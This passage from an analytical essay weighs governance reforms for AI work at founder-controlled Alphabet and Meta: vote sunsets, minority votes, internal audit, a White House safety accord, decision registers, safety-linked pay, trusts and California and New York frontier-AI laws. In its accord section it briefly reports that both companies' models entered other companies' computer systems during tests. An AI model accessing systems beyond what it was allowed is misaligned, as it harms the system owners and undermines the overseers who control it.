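The founders of the software company Twilio lost their extra votes in June 2023, when a clause ended them seven years after the company listed. Activist investors pressed for lower costs and the sale of a division, and the co-founder and chief executive, Jeff Lawson, left in January 2024. Investors who can remove a founder that quickly could do so over a dangerous AI product, but also because the founder had delayed a profitable one for more testing.

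None of the 2026 AI proposals at Alphabet or Meta would have passed even if every share had carried one vote. The founders would still have had large blocks of votes, about 11% for Page and Brin together and 13.5% for Zuckerberg. A sunset on the founders' extra votes would probably matter most after an AI disaster that hurt the share price, when other shareholders might want a new chief executive and the founder did not.

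In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon object to ending founders' extra votes on a fixed date. They argue that nobody can know at the time of listing when a founder will stop being useful, and that a founder who is about to lose control may act against other shareholders' interests before the deadline. They prefer clauses that depend on events, such as the founder's departure. A clause could also end the extra votes when the founder's stake falls below a threshold. If the threshold were 10%, Zuckerberg would lose his extra votes if he sold half of his stake under his 2026 agreement, which would leave him with 6.7% of Meta.

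A founder can easily block a sunset on ten-vote shares at an existing company. Adding one requires a charter change, which needs a majority of all votes. Delaware law also generally requires a separate majority of any class of shares that would lose its special rights, so holders of the ten-vote shares would have to agree to give up their own advantage. Meta's special committee asked Zuckerberg for a sunset in 2026, and he refused.

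Alphabet is slightly different because neither founder has a majority of the ten-vote Class B shares. Page has about 46% of them and Brin about 43%. If the board proposed a sunset, one founder and enough of the remaining Class B holders could pass it against the other founder's wishes. Neither founder has shown any public sign of wanting a sunset.

### Separate votes for outside shareholders

A more limited reform would leave the founders' votes unchanged but require outside shareholders' approval for decisions in which a founder has a personal interest. Libbey, who teaches management at Loyola University Chicago, argues that American companies lack a consistent requirement of this kind. Such a rule would have stopped Google's non-voting shares in 2012 and Facebook's in 2016, since most outside votes opposed both plans. Meta would also have needed outside shareholders' approval in 2026.

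This would preserve the directors' bargaining power, but it wouldn't give shareholders a vote on whether to release a chatbot. To influence products, outside shareholders would need more say over who sits on the board. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani proposed letting outside investors elect some independent directors, or at least veto their election and removal. Hamdani also co-wrote the best-known defence of founder control, so a person can support this reform and still think that founders should run their companies.

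British listing rules introduced in 2014 contain a weaker version. At a company with a controlling shareholder, independent directors need a majority of all votes and a majority of the other shareholders' votes. If the other shareholders reject a candidate, the company can hold a second vote after 90 days, and the controlling shareholder can win that one. A rejection embarrasses the company and delays the director's election, but the other shareholders don't get the final decision. At Meta in 2026, the rule would probably have forced a second vote on John Elkann, because an estimated 55% of the other shareholders' votes went against him.

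Under Bebchuk and Hamdani's stronger version, a director could press Zuckerberg to delay a model without fear of losing the seat. But the director would then depend on outside shareholders, most of whom voted against the AI proposals. Another objection is that a small group of investors could block a good plan until they got better terms. This is less likely at companies as large as Alphabet and Meta, where no outside holder comes close to a blocking stake.

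The founders could vote down a charter change that gave outside shareholders these votes, but not a stock exchange rule. Exchanges compete for listings, however, and have little reason to antagonize Alphabet and Meta, two of their largest customers. The SEC probably can't impose the reform on its own authority, because in 1990 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' voting rights that Congress had not authorized. Delaware could impose it, but the state's 2025 law reduced the need for votes by outside shareholders.

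Publishing the results of each vote by share class would be much easier. *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in the database of the investor network PRI, contains a shareholder proposal that Meta start doing this with its 2027 annual meeting. The Council of Institutional Investors recommends the practice, and some companies already follow it. The proposal's sponsors argue that disclosure would let ordinary shareholders see how Meta responds when most of them disagree with Zuckerberg.

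The figures would replace estimates that depend on assumptions about how insiders voted, and would make it harder for directors to ignore a defeat among outside shareholders. But the figures would probably have helped the boards on AI by confirming that most outside shareholders rejected each proposal.

### Internal auditors who report to the board

Better information would help directors only if it reached them in time. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that AI developers employ internal auditors, a common practice in other industries. These auditors check whether a company's risk management works. They are independent of senior managers and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

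Many companies use the Three Lines Model to organise risk management. The teams that build a product manage its risks. Specialists in areas such as safety and compliance help those teams and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, who take no part in building the product, check both groups' work and tell the directors what they find.

Internal auditors at Meta could have examined how staff approved the chatbot standards, learned of the safety staff's objections, and told the independent directors. They would not have decided whether romantic chatbots suited teenagers. Schuett also suggests that staff could take concerns to internal auditors, which would let a safety employee pursue a concern after a chief executive had rejected a recommendation.

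Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger controls and better fraud prevention. One study found that internal audits of computer systems can improve security. Much of this evidence is correlational, and well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors. It also comes from areas where auditors know what good practice looks like, but nobody has an equally reliable way to judge whether an AI model is safe.

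Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. Directors could reduce the danger of capture by controlling the chief auditor's pay and dismissal themselves. Meta's privacy programme already has a similar protection.

Alphabet and Meta already have internal auditors, so their boards would mainly need to extend the auditors' work to AI safety and hire people with the right skills. They would not need a shareholder vote or a charter change. Zuckerberg could try to talk the directors out of it or replace them, but removing directors over such an ordinary practice would be awkward to explain. The directors could still fail to act on an alarming report.

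### The White House accord

Google and Meta have already promised something similar. On September 29, 2026, they and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google and Zuckerberg for Meta. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

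According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and release frontier models should have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways.
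2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The accord would fill a clear gap, because neither company's committee charters provide for an outside auditor of AI safety. Meta also accepted a board role similar to the one in the European code, which it had refused to sign. Meta's and Google's models had both entered other companies' systems during tests, which is one of the dangers the accord lists.

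Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that each signatory would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The promise about directors is softer, since The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date.

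No deadline applies to the audit itself, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still learn nothing for a year. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Zuckerberg called it "a start" and said that directors would independently review the auditors' reports, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026).

The audits will be more useful if directors choose the auditors. American law already requires this for a listed company's accounts, because managers might otherwise hire an undemanding firm. A public body also inspects the firms that audit those accounts, but AI auditors have no equivalent inspector. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, although her company sells AI assurance and she would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms.

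A founder could end the arrangement by withdrawing from the accord, but would suffer some political damage. Meta might also face a claim for deceiving consumers if it falsely told the public that an auditor had approved its controls. But an auditor who followed the accord's list of risks could approve a model that behaved badly with children, since the list focuses on severe dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks.

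In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) offers one answer to Desai's question. The government would authorise and supervise private bodies that certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met the standards would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused their models.

Ball would have these bodies examine the whole company, because developers change their models too often for rules about individual models to keep up. An auditor could then review models that Google or Meta used only internally and how staff tested them. Such audits would have been useful in 2026, when the companies' models caused trouble before release.

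Several certifying bodies would compete, which could lead them to develop better methods or lead companies to seek the easiest certificate. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against the second outcome. The legal protection is a bigger concern, because lawsuits have been among the few outside pressures to produce clear results at these companies. The protection would cover misuse by customers, such as fraud committed using Gemini, so it shouldn't protect Meta if its own chatbot harmed a child who used it normally. A founder couldn't block the law, but could keep the company out of the scheme and accept the greater risk of lawsuits.

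### A public register of decisions

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies name the person responsible for each important decision about advanced AI. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. It would later add the outcome to the record.

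The public would see a summary that included the decision-maker's name and whether anyone had objected. The summary would leave out the objectors' names so that junior staff could object without becoming targets, but an independent supervisor would see the full record. The register would cover releases and earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

Meta's 2024 decision on parental controls would have been a good candidate for a register. The public learned of it two years later, from employees' second-hand accounts in messages disclosed in a lawsuit. The register would have required whoever refused the controls to sign the decision and answer the safety staff's objections in writing. That might have changed the decision, or at least removed the doubt about who made it.

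The paper proposes two other measures. Under the first, each developer would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. If a model took 120 days to build and 150 days to check, the company could start on its successor before the checkers had finished, and unresolved problems would pile up. The second would give the supervisor the power to stop a dangerous training run or release. All the developers would pay into a fund that supports the supervisor, so no single company could cut off its funding.

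A company could publish the register and the two figures immediately, without waiting for competitors. The power to stop work would need a contract and eventually a law, because a company that accepted it alone might fall behind. The evidence for the plan is mostly comparisons with older institutions such as bank supervision, and the authors call these "principles, not proof". They also disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review.

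A register could make executives choose whichever option was easiest to defend. It would also create evidence for anyone suing the company, so company lawyers would probably oppose it. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that reviewers should judge how somebody made a decision, not how it turned out, and that a good record would protect a reasonable decision that ended badly.

Founder control would also limit what a register could achieve. The paper accepts that if a record can't lead to any consequence, "the name is decoration". A register could reveal that Zuckerberg had overruled his safety staff, but directors who tried to dismiss him would still risk their own seats. It would work better for executives below him and for Pichai, who need other people's support to keep their jobs. Management could also decline to keep a register.

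### Pay tied to safety

Directors can change executives' incentives, for example by linking their pay to child safety, without changing anyone's voting rights. A 2026 shareholder proposal at Meta was only for a report on whether the company could do this, and it won 3.4% of the vote.

Other companies have tied bonuses to safety or security. In 2024, after serious security failures, Microsoft announced that it would base a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses on cybersecurity. The same year, after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing made safety and quality count for 60% of annual bonuses at its commercial aircraft division. Neither case proves that such bonuses make products safer, because both companies made many other reforms at the same time.

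The best-known warning about safety bonuses comes from Transocean, the offshore drilling company that owned the Deepwater Horizon rig. The rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven people. Transocean then told shareholders that it had had its best year for safety by its own statistical measures, and paid bonuses partly on that basis. Its executives later gave the safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

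Meta could make the same mistake if it rewarded managers for a low number of complaints, since they could make complaints harder to file. An outside auditor could choose and check the measure instead. The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states will already test some protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, so the directors could use those results rather than create their own measure.

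Tying Meta's cash bonuses to safety would have little effect because the bonuses are too small. If the directors instead made a fifth of the ordinary share awards depend on safety, three of Meta's top executives would each have about $9.4 million at risk at the March 2026 share price. It would make sense to hold those shares back for several years, because harm from an AI product may take that long to appear.

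The directors could do this by changing future awards, without a shareholder vote. Zuckerberg might not object, since he takes no share awards. But that also means no pay condition can influence him, and he reportedly made the decision on parental controls.

### Control by a trust or foundation

Some AI developers have tried to put their purpose above profit by changing who chooses the directors. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. It also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a special class of shares.

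According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, these shares were designed to let the trustees elect three of Anthropic's five directors, with investors and employees electing one each. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The arrangement therefore protects a majority of the board from investors who want faster profits.

But somebody also has to make sure the trustees do their job. Anthropic's lawyers said the company and sufficiently large groups of shareholders could sue the trustees. The chapter points out that shareholders have little reason to sue trustees who let the company release an unsafe but profitable model.

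OpenAI uses a foundation instead. After a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company but kept the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to halt a release. OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, including that its directors would consider only its mission when deciding on safety and security. State officials can therefore enforce parts of the arrangement, which partly solves the problem of who oversees the trustees.

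*Amoral Drift*, published before that restructuring, argues that both companies protected their boards from shareholders but not from the kind of pressure that employees and Microsoft used to get Sam Altman reinstated. The chapter also argues that public benefit status probably adds little, because only shareholders can sue to enforce a company's public purpose and courts rarely second-guess how directors balance it against profit.

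The research that the chapter reviews, much of it from Europe, found that older foundation-owned companies are relatively successful financially and may be better at keeping to a long-term mission. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors feel responsible for the company as owners but stay separate from its managers. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to develop that sense of ownership, since they serve short terms and two had already left without being replaced.

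A listed company can have this structure. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls about 77% of the votes at the drug maker Novo Nordisk with about 28% of the shares. In October 2025 it used that power to replace the chair and most of the other independent directors. The dispute was mainly about commercial performance and how quickly the board should change, so it shows that a foundation can act but doesn't show that one would act on safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, so it may soon offer a closer comparison.

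The founders could create something similar at Alphabet or Meta almost entirely by themselves. Since 2020, Delaware law has let a company become a public benefit corporation with a simple majority of the votes, which the founders have. They could also support a charter change that let an independent trust elect some directors. Giving away their shares would not be enough, because the shares would normally convert to one vote each when transferred. If Zuckerberg transferred his whole stake, the new owner would have only 13.5% of Meta's votes.

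Nobody can force a founder to adopt any of these reforms. Page and Brin controlled Google when it refused to give DeepMind more independence, and Zuckerberg spent much of 2026 negotiating to keep his votes. The founders may eventually change their minds as they age and plan for succession. Meta has long told investors that if Zuckerberg died, control of his shares would pass to people or entities he had chosen. He could choose a well-designed trust or relatives with no interest in AI safety.

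A trust would face somewhat different pressures at these companies than at OpenAI. Alphabet and Meta own much of their computing power and earn large advertising profits, so no supplier could cripple them as easily as Microsoft could have crippled OpenAI. Researchers could still leave, and investors would probably sue if a trust gave up too much profit.

### State laws on frontier AI

State laws bind a company regardless of who controls it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and develop the largest models. Alphabet and Meta are covered if their models use enough computing power. Covered companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.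 If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

One provision requires large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers internally. The company must pass these reports and its responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to give it to that person. A founder therefore can't legally keep such warnings from the rest of the board.

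New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Alphabet and Meta can easily afford these penalties, so the laws will probably influence them more through publicity and lawsuits.

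The frontier AI laws would have done little about Meta's romantic chatbots. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Chatbots usually harm teenagers in separate conversations, so those harms are unlikely to meet this definition.

A separate California law on companion chatbots, also in force since January 2026, comes closer. Companies must take steps to keep sexually explicit material away from users they know are minors, and must remind those users that they are talking to a machine and should take breaks. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. If 100,000 teenagers each proved one violation, the company would owe at least $100 million, 100 times the maximum penalty for a single breach of the frontier law.

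Founders can't vote against a state law, but their companies can campaign against it. In 2025, Meta created a political committee in California to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation of technology. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Congress could also override them. Supporters of a national standard argue that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Their argument would be stronger if Congress had passed a national law with similar duties, but the White House accord is voluntary.

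The state laws also leave each developer to write its own framework, so they don't set a minimum level of safety. Zuckerberg could still lower Meta's standards, though California would require Meta to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
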